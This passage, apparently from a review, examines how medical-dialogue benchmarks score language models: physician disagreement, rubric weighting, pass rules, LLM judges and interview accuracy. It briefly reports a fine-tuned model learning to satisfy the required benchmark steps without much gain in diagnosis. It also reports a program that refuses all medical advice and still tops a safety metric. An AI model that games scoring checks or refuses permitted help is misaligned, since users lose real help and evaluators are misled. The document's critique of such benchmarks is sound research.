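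The rubrics have about two criteria per task, compared with about eleven in HealthBench. Physicians can therefore concentrate on what matters most, but a single disputed judgment can change half the score.

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) found that about 86% of the physicians' criteria concerning clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of medical practice estimate that doctors follow guidelines only 55–60% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors who grade an abstract task defer to official documents and leave out what they have learned from treating patients.

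The ClinConsensus project found a similar gap between what doctors put in a rubric and what they put in their own answers. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group marked their answers against the criteria. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Doctors writing for colleagues may leave out what seems obvious, so a low score need not mean poor care. A model can therefore outscore doctors on a rubric by writing more thorough answers.

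### Measuring agreement beyond chance

If two raters pass most answers, they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two doctors grade the same 400 answers. Each passes 77% of them, and they agree on 77.5%. These figures are hypothetical but close to the overall rates in HealthBench.

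| | Second doctor passes | Second doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor passes | 263 | 45 |
| First doctor fails | 45 | 47 |

Both doctors would pass an answer by chance 59.3% of the time and both would fail it 5.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 64.6%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most of the agreement in the table comes from answers that both doctors pass. Each doctor fails 92 answers, but the other doctor fails only 47 of those, or about half. The doctors therefore agree much less about failures, which matter more in a safety test.

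Kappa also drops when one label is much more common than the other, as in the antidepressant study. If the doctors in that study had each passed half the answers, the same 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55. Farrow and colleagues had the same problem in a study where 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, judged whether errors planted in an answer could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For errors that stated a wrong fact or gave a wrong instruction, two reviewers agreed 84% of the time. But 87% of their labels were "yes", so kappa was only 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.57. A good report therefore gives the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa.

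Doctors can disagree even about facts. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. The physicians disagreed on 1,258 of them, or about a quarter. Those counts give a kappa of roughly 0.26. Even when two doctors agree, they can share the same mistake, and HealthBench has no data on patients' outcomes against which to check their judgments.

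### Where the disagreement comes from

HealthBench's developers attributed disagreement between doctors to causes including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and doctors' differing tolerance of risk. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure such influences in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The doctors had disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The analysis codes each judgment as 1 if the physician decided that the reply met the criterion and 0 if not. It then splits the variance of these labels (how much they differ) by source.

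| Source | Share of the variance in labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded the reply | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

The first figure means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points, so a benchmark could not fix the problem by dismissing a few graders. The second figure mostly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement instead of the labels, the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of it.

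They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. That overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model has no separate term for the reply, so the 81.8% also includes differences between good and bad replies, on which the physicians agreed. The overall figures allow a rough split. Two labels that differ in 22.5% of cases have a within-case variance of about 0.11 (0.225 ÷ 2), compared with a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement would then account for about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points, and differences between replies for about 20.

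Little else predicted which cases the physicians would dispute. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own specialty agreed no more often than others, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and one that used the full text did no better than chance.

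The dispute rate varied somewhat with the subject. It was 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for asking the user for more information. The last two are central to diagnostic dialogue, because a system has to recognise when a patient needs urgent care and ask good questions.

### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern concerned the type of uncertainty in a conversation. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by whether the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous wording, which more information could resolve, or from medicine itself.

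| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Doctors who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good reply should say so. But if a user writes only that she has had a headache for three weeks, one doctor may picture a student before her exams and another a woman of 74. Only the first doctor would accept advice to take painkillers and wait.

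Some of the difference may arise because conversations with missing context were judged on harder criteria, such as whether the reply asked for enough information. The analysis does not seem to adjust for the criteria physicians applied, because the odds ratio matches the raw percentages.

The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information and disputed 13% of those with no uncertainty, so the tags could not predict individual disputes. Supplying the missing information could still be worthwhile. If the dispute rate for cases with missing information fell to the rate for cases with no uncertainty, the rate across all three groups would fall from about 19% to 13%, provided that the missing information caused the disputes.

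When doctors disagree because a conversation with a fixed ending leaves out facts, such as the user's age or whether she can reach a hospital, test designers can add them. They can't do this in a diagnostic dialogue, because the system is being tested on whether it finds those facts. But they can let the annotators read the full case record, which the system can't see. The annotators would then all be judging the same patient, and could see exactly which facts the system had failed to obtain.

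The criteria can also be more specific. For the headache patient, "asks about pain when chewing before naming a diagnosis" is easier to apply than "gathers appropriate context". Borgohain and Mariathas found that criteria that relied more on value judgments led to more disagreement, although wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Better wording should therefore help a little, but it is more direct to have several doctors try out each criterion and ask them why they disagreed.

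Part of the disagreement may arise because the same doctor can judge the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency. Having more doctors grade each case would average out such inconsistency, but 94% of the cases had only two graders.

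### Noise or information

One way to deal with disagreement is to treat it as noise and take a majority vote. If each doctor is right more often than not and they make mistakes independently, the majority will be right more often than a single doctor. A vote also produces one label, which makes scores easy to compute. But a vote needs at least three doctors to settle a disagreement, and most disputes in HealthBench are ties between two.

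Others argue that disagreement contains information that a majority vote discards. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting suppresses minority views, especially on questions of safety. It adds that agreement statistics make this worse, because a team can raise its score by removing the annotators or labels that differ from the rest.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement. Annotators may have misunderstood the task, which calls for better training. The instructions may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer ones. Or people may hold different values, which calls for a decision about whose values should count. A majority vote treats all three alike. In the chatbot data, most demographic groups considered unsafe some replies that the majority had labelled safe. In one comparison, college-educated raters objected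 to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while raters with less education accepted it.

Those raters were not chosen as medical experts, but the same arithmetic applies to doctors. Suppose an answer contains a danger that only 30% of doctors would notice. If three doctors grade it independently, the chance that at least two of them object is 22%, so the answer will usually pass a majority vote. The chance that at least one objects is 66%.

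Failing every answer that draws a single objection would cause the opposite problem, the rejection of safe answers. If each of three doctors wrongly objects to 10% of safe answers, 27% of those answers will draw at least one objection, while 3% will draw objections from a majority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may only mean that one annotator misread the text. A sensible compromise is to have another doctor review any answer that one grader calls dangerous, and to record the reason for the objection.

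Voting on grading criteria can also remove a warning before anyone grades an answer. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultations, three experts voted on each proposed criterion, which needed at least two votes to stay. This filters out one expert's personal preferences. But if only one of the three knows that a symptom can signal an emergency, the criterion may be dropped, and a system that never asks about the symptom would then lose no marks.

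The doctor in the minority is sometimes the more lenient one. In Afrasyab's study, two stricter raters outvoted a clinician who had accepted 70% of the replies, and only 54% were accepted by majority vote. Afrasyab therefore also reported results against each independent clinician separately. Benchmark developers can similarly publish every label and score agreed and disputed cases separately. Readers could then tell whether a model had made a clear mistake or had given an answer that a minority of doctors supported.

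Reviewers' written reasons can show why they disagree. Farrow and colleagues describe an answer about hair transplants in which the planted error was an invented study cited to support a correct figure. A physiotherapist said this could not change the patient's treatment, because the answer already set out the risks and benefits. A doctor said it could, because the patient might agree to surgery because of evidence that did not exist. Neither disputed that the study was invented. The two reviewers gave the same answer in only two of the nine cases of fabricated evidence. A third vote would have produced a majority each time, but it would have been more useful to ask separately whether the evidence was real and whether it could affect the patient's decision.

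## Scoring the conversation

When an interview ends, the scorer has a transcript and a diagnosis, and often a log of tests and some advice. Each can be graded separately, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another. For the headache patient, a scorer could grade seven things.

| What the scorer grades | What earns full marks | How a poor system could still score well |
|---|---|---|
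| Final diagnosis | Giant cell arteritis | Guessing it from her age and the new headache |
| Differential diagnosis | Giant cell arteritis at or near the top | Listing every known cause of headache |
| Must-ask topics | Questions about scalp, jaw and eyesight | Asking all three and ignoring the answers |
| Tests ordered | A blood test for inflammation | Ordering every test available |
| Advice | Urgent steroids and a same-day eye assessment | Sending every patient to hospital |
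| Manner | A clear explanation of why she must go today | Being kind and clear about the wrong disease |
| Length | Stopping once there is enough to act on | Stopping too soon |

### Matching the diagnosis

Mohamed and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether a system's one-line answer matches the reference diagnosis. They instruct it to accept synonyms, abbreviations and small differences in detail, such as "pneumonia" for community-acquired pneumonia. It must reject a symptom, a broader category such as "infection" for bacterial meningitis, and a disease that the system mentions only to rule it out. An answer that names several diseases passes only if it clearly gives the right one as the diagnosis.

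Applied to the headache patient, these rules would probably give the following verdicts.

| The system's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal arteritis | Correct | Older name for the same disease |
| Vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) | Incorrect | Broader category |
| Ischaemic optic neuropathy (damage to the optic nerve from lost blood supply) | Incorrect | A complication of the disease, not the disease itself |
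| Tension headache, or less likely giant cell arteritis | Incorrect | Right disease, but as second choice |
| Giant cell arteritis or migraine | Incorrect | No commitment |

Near misses like these are common. Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 943 failed interviews by three models. In 40% of them the model hedged or talked generally about further tests, and in 13% it gave a broad label where the case supported a specific disease. The two groups can overlap. Some of these answers would have passed under a looser rule, such as the one in Doctorina MedBench.

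Neither rule measures how safe the answer is. Under the strict rule, a system fails whether it tells a patient that she has either giant cell arteritis or migraine and needs tests today, or tells her that she has a tension headache. But the first answer leaves her much better off.

One alternative is to score the whole differential diagnosis. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, convert each diagnosis to a standard disease code and give more credit when the right diseases are near the top of the list. A case can have several correct diagnoses, and the common or dangerous ones count for more. They also compute an F1 score for the main diagnoses:

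$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct diagnoses the system named, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number it missed. If a system gives giant cell arteritis, migraine and tension headache as its main diagnoses for the headache patient, it scores 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5. Naming giant cell arteritis alone scores 1. The formula discourages listing every possible diagnosis, but it also penalises a doctor who keeps a reasonable alternative open.

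A model's measured performance can differ greatly depending on whether the test scores the differential diagnosis or the final diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* reports a study of 21 models on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis and less than 40% on the final diagnosis.

### Making a must-ask list

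The simplest way to score history-taking is to count how many of the recorded facts the system obtained, but most of those facts do little to settle the diagnosis. On MedRoundsQA, Kimi K2.5 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the fifteen models, 42%, but obtained only 14% of the recorded facts.

Counting the facts a model obtains is also difficult. The medical model HuatuoGPT obtained 37% of the facts by the main MedRoundsQA measure. A separate analysis of 300 cases counted only facts that a question explicitly asked for, and put the same model at 1.3% or less in every category. Mohamed and colleagues call the second set of figures a lower bound, because their software does not always recognise what a question is about. Because the gap is so wide, neither result is a good measure of how thorough the model was.

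A must-ask list names only the points that matter. The KlinikeBench clinicians wrote theirs case by case. *MedDialogRubrics* has 5,200 invented cases and more than 60,000 criteria, about twelve per case, so its builders automated most of the work:

1. **Evidence retrieval.** For each case, software selects the relevant part of a database of medical knowledge drawn from clinical guidelines.
2. **Drafting.** A language model uses this evidence to propose several lists of questions that a competent doctor would ask.
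3. **Filtering.** Another model scores each list for relevance, coverage, repetition, clarity and agreement with the evidence. A further check looks for fixed requirements, such as covering the warning signs in the guidelines. If a list scores too low or fails the check, a model revises it and the software tests it again.
4. **Expert review.** The three experts whose votes decide which criteria stay also suggest changes in wording. The builders then merge criteria that overlap.

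For the headache patient, the questions about scalp, jaw and eyesight would come from a guideline on new headaches after 50. If the models left out one of these, the experts might not notice, because they vote on what the models propose. The published procedure doesn't describe a step where the experts add missing topics.

Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ for its importance, and an LLM judge decides whether the interview met it ($m_i = 1$) or not ($m_i = 0$):

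$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighting the criteria can fix the checklist from the first section, on which the good interviewer scored only one point more than the one who missed the disease. Suppose asking about eyesight is worth 5 points, the jaw 5, the scalp 3, onset 2 and sleep 1. The good interviewer, who asked about everything except sleep, scores 15 out of 16. The other, who asked only about onset and sleep, scores 3.

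Of the four models tested on *MedDialogRubrics*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at about 52%. The paper doesn't make clear what this figure measures. The text describes it as the share of criteria that the model covered, which would mean that even the best model missed nearly half. The graph's caption calls it precision, which would be the share of the model's questions that matched a criterion. A model that asked only three questions, all matching criteria, would score very high on precision but low on coverage.

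Qiao and colleagues instead started from practice, analysing 35,792 de-identified online consultations from 17 medical departments in China to see which facts doctors usually obtained before each diagnosis. They added facts from guidelines and textbooks, had clinicians prune the result, and kept at most twelve facts per diagnosis. Lists made this way are realistic about what a short consultation can cover, but they may reflect the habits of busy doctors, including leaving out questions those doctors tend to skip.

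### Twenty-two metrics, or 105

MedConsultBench follows an online consultation through history-taking, diagnosis, treatment planning and the patient's follow-up questions. Twelve of its 22 metrics make up the overall score: five for the history, two for the diagnosis, three for the treatment and two for the follow-up. The other ten help locate the cause of a failure. Among other things, the history metrics penalise low-value questions and check whether the system's next question is one a real doctor would have asked at that point.

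With this many metrics, faults in a single formula are easy to miss. Qiao and colleagues define the completeness of a history as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{essential facts obtained}}{\text{essential facts in the case}} \times \frac{20}{\text{turns taken}}$$

where 20 is the maximum number of turns. Suppose the headache patient has ten essential facts. A system that obtains all ten in ten turns scores 2. A system that obtains three in two turns and then announces a diagnosis scores 3. As published, the formula can rank a hasty interview above a complete one. Real doctors averaged 1.785 on this metric and the best model 0.81, a gap that may reflect the doctors' speed as much as their thoroughness.

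A program can score well on safety without giving any help. Qiao and colleagues tested a program on 50 cases in which it refused every request for medical advice. It scored 0.95 for avoiding dangerous treatment plans, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.91. The program would have ranked first on safety alone, but it scored zero for both history and diagnosis, so its failure is clear from the full set of metrics.

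Adding requirements also lowers scores. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 19 models, averaged 0.76 on static measures, 0.64 once Qiao and colleagues added requirements for the process, and 0.52 with all the requirements. Models did worst when a patient raised a new constraint, such as the cost of a drug, and the model had to revise the plan without making it worse. Gemini 3 Pro managed this in 49% of cases, compared with 81% in the real consultations.

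*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) scores each conversation on up to 105 dimensions in 29 categories, including manner and conciseness. The scale runs from 1 to 4, with no midpoint, so the judge has to decide whether the behaviour was competent. For each category, one language model writes an imaginary panel discussion of the conversation, then another reads the discussion and the transcript and assigns the scores. Nine models held 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients.

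The category scores show weaknesses that an average would hide. GPT-5 led in most clinical categories, but the OpenAI models scored 20% or less on conciseness, repetition and the pacing of questions. Fajardo and colleagues convert a 1-to-4 scale to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 4 as 100%, so GPT-5's 60–70% for core medical competence is about 3 out of 4, which counts as competent.

All nine models did poorly on differential diagnosis, but this result is hard to generalise. Only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis, all 24 had anxiety or depression, and the system received that complaint before the conversation began. The scores on the 105 dimensions are also not independent, because a single panel discussion influences every score in its category. All the judges were Gemini 2.5 models, and one of the models they graded was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that they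 do not know how well these judges agree with medical experts and that they did not test other judges.

### One strict rule

A stricter method than averaging gives credit for a correct answer only when the process was also sound. Scale Labs scored 16 AI systems this way after they investigated patients' records and gave a verdict. The best system's verdicts were correct 76.1% of the time. When Scale Labs counted only correct verdicts based on a sound investigation, the systems' scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and their ranking changed.

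KlinikeBench's pass rule applies the idea to diagnostic dialogue. In full, it is:

$$s = D \times W \times A \times \mathbf{1}[H = 1]$$

$D$ is 1 if the diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative. $W$ is 1 if the system used every required tool, for instance to order a test or make a referral. $A$ is 1 if it met the constraints on those actions, such as requesting a scan of the right part of the body. $H$ is the share of must-ask topics that the system raised, and the last term is 1 only if it raised them all. A topic does not count if the patient brought it up unprompted. A system that gave the headache patient the right diagnosis and arranged the right treatment would still fail if it never asked about her scalp.

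Fang and colleagues ran 31 models once on each of the 333 cases. The results date from about September 2026, so they do not include models released since then.

| System under test | Passed | Right diagnosis | All required tools | Must-ask topics raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
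| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.7% | 86.2% | 36.6% | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.4% | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1% | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |
| Average of all 31 | 13.4% | 73.6% | 27.9% | – |

The best diagnosis accuracy was 90.7%, but the best pass rate was 29.4%. Most of the gap comes from the required tools, which no model completed in more than 53.8% of cases. GPT-5.3 Codex diagnosed 84.4% of the patients correctly but almost never took every required action. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised most of the must-ask topics but usually named the wrong disease.

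The must-ask column looks better than it is, because it averages over topics while the rule requires all of them. If a system raises each topic with a probability of 90%, independently, it raises all four topics of a typical case only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). Multiplying this by Claude Opus 5's figures for diagnosis and tools gives

$$0.907 \times 0.441 \times 0.66 \approx 0.26$$

which is close to its actual pass rate. A low pass rate can therefore come from ordinary omissions spread over many interviews. It does not imply that 70% of the interviews were dangerous.

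Some systems also ran out of steps. The main test allowed 32, counting both messages and tool calls. In a trial on 50 cases, increasing the limit to 45 raised Grok 4.7's pass rate from 22% to 50%, and the share of cases in which it completed the required tools from 46% to 80%. With no limit it passed only 30%, so part of the rise in its pass rate at 45 steps was probably luck. The changes for the other four models in the trial were all small enough to be chance.

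### Is every required step necessary?

The strict rule is only as good as the list of actions it requires. Suppose a system recognises that the headache patient may go blind and sends her straight to an emergency department, leaving the blood test to the doctors there. Many clinicians would accept that, but the system would fail if the case writer had listed the blood test as a required action.

Fang and colleagues do not report how often a second clinician would have required the same steps. Physicians often disagree about what a good reply needs, so some of the requirements are probably matters of preference. Fang and colleagues also give no pass rate for human doctors. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met only about a third of the criteria, so a practising doctor might well fail many KlinikeBench cases too. Without a human pass rate for comparison, the 29.4% is more useful for ranking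 models than for judging whether any of them is competent.

The rule is also lenient about tool use. The average case offers about eleven tools and requires about six. The formula does not penalize unnecessary tests, so a system could meet the tool requirement by using every tool, provided it stayed within the step limit. The software checks only that each required tool's name appears in the log, so a system could order a scan, ignore the result and still get credit.

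A model can learn to satisfy the rule without improving as much at diagnosis. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 interviews that had passed. On 50 new cases, it completed the required tools in 33%, up from 3% before training, and covered 78% of must-ask topics, up from 40%. Its diagnosis accuracy rose less, from 26% to 39%. Evidently, the model learned in large part which steps the benchmark requires.

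After further training, this model interviewed a patient with ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm. It raised all five must-ask topics and used the required tools, but its later messages were garbled. It recorded a diagnosis only when it ran out of steps, and then gave a broad one with high confidence. GPT-6 Astra asked the same patient focused questions, explained why hospital admission was needed, and recorded a specific diagnosis. Both systems passed. The rule doesn't test whether a patient could have understood the conversation, although a patient who can't follow the advice is unlikely to act on it.

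### Validating an LLM judge

An LLM judge usually assesses both diagnosis matching and coverage of must-ask topics, so its mistakes affect the score. Researchers compare its ratings with doctors' ratings to find out how often it is wrong. This comparison is misleading if they adjust the judge's prompt until its ratings match the doctors' on the same examples.

Mohamed and colleagues avoided this with a locked protocol. Three resident physicians independently labelled 300 interviews, and the team used the majority label as the reference. The team developed the judge's prompt on 100 of these interviews, froze it, and then tested it on the other 200. GPT-4o's labels matched the physicians' on 88–90% of the diagnoses, with a kappa of about 0.70 to 0.80. With 200 interviews, the margin of error is about four percentage points. GPT-4o also outperformed the other candidate judges on the same interviews.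 If the team chose it for that reason, its measured agreement is slightly inflated.

*MedDialogRubrics* used a panel of three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and compared the panel's judgments with those of experts on 300 cases. When the majority decided, F1 scores for agreement with the experts were between 75% and 79%. Requiring all three judges to accept a criterion generally lowered agreement. Letting any one judge accept it raised agreement slightly for GPT-5's interviews, but the paper rejected this option because it risks giving credit for questions that nobody asked. Two of the three judges were also among the four models under test.

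Having a model grade the same outputs twice is a weaker check, because the model can make the same mistake both times. For MedConsultBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two sets of scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92, which shows that its grading is fairly consistent.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the score. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If $p$ is the true share of correct answers, the share that the judge accepts is

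$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 89% of correct diagnoses and rejects 89% of wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of a system's diagnoses, the system's true accuracy is (0.30 + 0.89 − 1) ÷ (0.89 + 0.89 − 1), or about 24%. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, about 244 are correct, and the judge accepts 217 of them. It also accepts 83 of the 756 wrong ones, for a total of 300. When most diagnoses are wrong, even a low rate of false acceptance lets many wrong ones pass.

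The 0.89 here is an assumption based on the overall agreement in MedRoundsQA, because the published results do not separate sensitivity from specificity. The distinction matters because judges with different sensitivity and specificity can have the same overall agreement with doctors. Each judge below would agree with doctors about 89% of the time if 30% of the answers were truly correct.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
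|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 30% | 19% |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 30% | 36% |

The MedRoundsQA results give some evidence of which row is closest. Six of the models scored 4–6% on the hard cases. A judge with a specificity of 0.89 would accept about 11% of answers even if all of them were wrong, so the benchmark's judge must have a specificity nearer 0.95 on those cases. If that holds for the rest of the benchmark, the judge is too strict and the models' true accuracy is somewhat higher than the published figures. The team has already had physicians label 200 interviews, so it could settle the question by publishing the two rates.

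The correction leaves rankings unchanged as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every system. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's style of answer, the correction must use separate error rates for each model.

### Changing the judge

Fang and colleagues tested how much KlinikeBench scores depend on the judge by having several models grade the same transcripts. The test covered eight systems and 50 cases. GPT-5.4-mini, the usual judge, graded every transcript twice.

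| System under test | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini again | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 28% | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 26% | 32% | 28% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 26% | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 18% | 24% | 16% | 14% |
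| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The broad ranking is similar across judges, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash always at the bottom and the same three systems generally at the top. First place depends more on the judge. GPT-6 Astra leads or ties for the lead with the GPT and Grok judges, but drops to third with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average pass rate also varies, from 15% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 21% with GPT-5.4, so scores from different judges are not comparable. The Gemini judge shows no sign of favouring its own family, since it scored Gemini 3.8 Flash lower than any other judge did.

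When GPT-5.4-mini judged the eight systems a second time, the scores of five changed by two to four points, even though Fang and colleagues had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

These figures probably understate how much the judges disagree. The judges regraded only the must-ask topics, and a new verdict on a topic changes the result only if the system passed everything else. For example, an interview that lacked a required test fails however the judge grades the questions. The judges also didn't regrade the diagnoses, so the swap can't show how the ranking would change under a stricter or looser standard for a correct diagnosis.

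## How models perform when they must ask for the information

In January 2025, Shreya Johri and colleagues published CRAFT-MD, an early large test in which language models diagnosed less accurately when they had to question a patient. Johri's team turned 2,000 short case descriptions into conversations with a simulated patient and tested GPT-4 and older models. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* later reused 799 of the cases to test newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini diagnosed 94% to 99% of them correctly when given the whole written case and a list of possible answers. It is less clear how much of this accuracy remains when models must interview the patient, because two large comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results.

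### The same cases, read and then asked

Each model in MedRoundsQA interviewed the simulated patient and also took a single-turn test on the same cases, in which it read the whole case record except the diagnosis and named the disease. Mohamed and colleagues found that all fifteen models scored 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the interview.

| Model | Reading the record | Interviewing | Share of accuracy kept | Average turns |
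|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 58% | 13.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.3% | 36.4% | 60% | 10.8 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 59% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 47% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 41% | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 39% | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 60% | 11.3 |

Measuring the drop in points makes weak models look better than they are. Phi-4 lost 13 points, the fewest of any model, because it had diagnosed only a third of the records correctly to begin with. Kimi K2.5 lost 30 points but kept about the same share of its original accuracy as Phi-4 did.

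Neither version gives the model a list of answers to choose from. Adding the exam's answer options raised single-turn scores by 10 to 26 points, so comparing a published exam score with an interview score overstates how much having to ask lowers the score.

An LLM judge rated 90% to 99% of the models' questions relevant, but the models obtained only 10% to 37% of the recorded facts, by an imperfect automatic count. Accuracy levelled off once the limit on interview length reached 6 to 12 turns, because the models mostly used the extra turns to ask questions of little value. Only HuatuoGPT clearly benefited from a higher limit.

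Mohamed and colleagues also report that models stopped early, meaning before the 20-turn limit, in 45% to nearly 100% of interviews. This includes interviews that ended because the model had learned enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early least often but was still among the less accurate models. Three resident physicians who interviewed the same simulated patient stopped after about seven turns on average, sooner than most of the models, and did better. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of whether an interviewer stopped too soon.

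In 30% of the failed interviews, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In 9%, it never produced a usable diagnosis. Hedging was the most common fault, and it often happened after the model had gathered enough evidence. Much of the drop may therefore come from how models end an interview, and a prompt that told them to give a single best diagnosis might reduce it.

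Mohamed and colleagues think the weaknesses come mainly from the models, because models given identical prompts stopped early at very different rates, and the residents did well with the same interface. But comparing models under one prompt does not show how they would all behave under another.

### Patients with less education

Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated simulated patients than with the most educated, although the case records were identical. Limited English fluency also lowered accuracy, while the patient's mood had only a small effect.

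In one heart failure case, a patient with low health literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model diagnosed a vague digestive complaint. A more articulate version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down and reach the right diagnosis. Both versions had the same record but volunteered different facts, so the difference in results reflects what patients mention as well as how they speak. Mohamed and colleagues did not report how doctors performed with each kind of patient, so it is unclear how much a good interviewer could reduce the difference.

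### Models that do better in conversation

Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison on all 333 KlinikeBench cases and published results for five models. Three did better in conversation than when they received the case in a single message. GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 percentage points, GPT-5.4-mini gained 8.7 and GPT-4o mini gained 2.4. The other two, both DeepSeek models, did far worse in conversation.

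| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 18.0% |

These three models looked almost equally capable until they had to conduct the interview themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 87.8% of the must-ask topics and GPT-5.4 only 73.5%, so poor questioning does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4 led by a much wider margin on tools, using all the required ones in 53.2% of cases, compared with 13.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

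In KlinikeBench, a system must type commands in a fixed format to order tests and record its diagnosis. The DeepSeek models may have had more trouble with the software, or with running out of steps, than with the medicine. Fang and colleagues note that the comparison measures how well a model controls the dialogue as well as how well it diagnoses. A count of the interviews that ended without a properly recorded diagnosis would show how much of the loss in performance came from the medicine.

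### Why the two comparisons disagree

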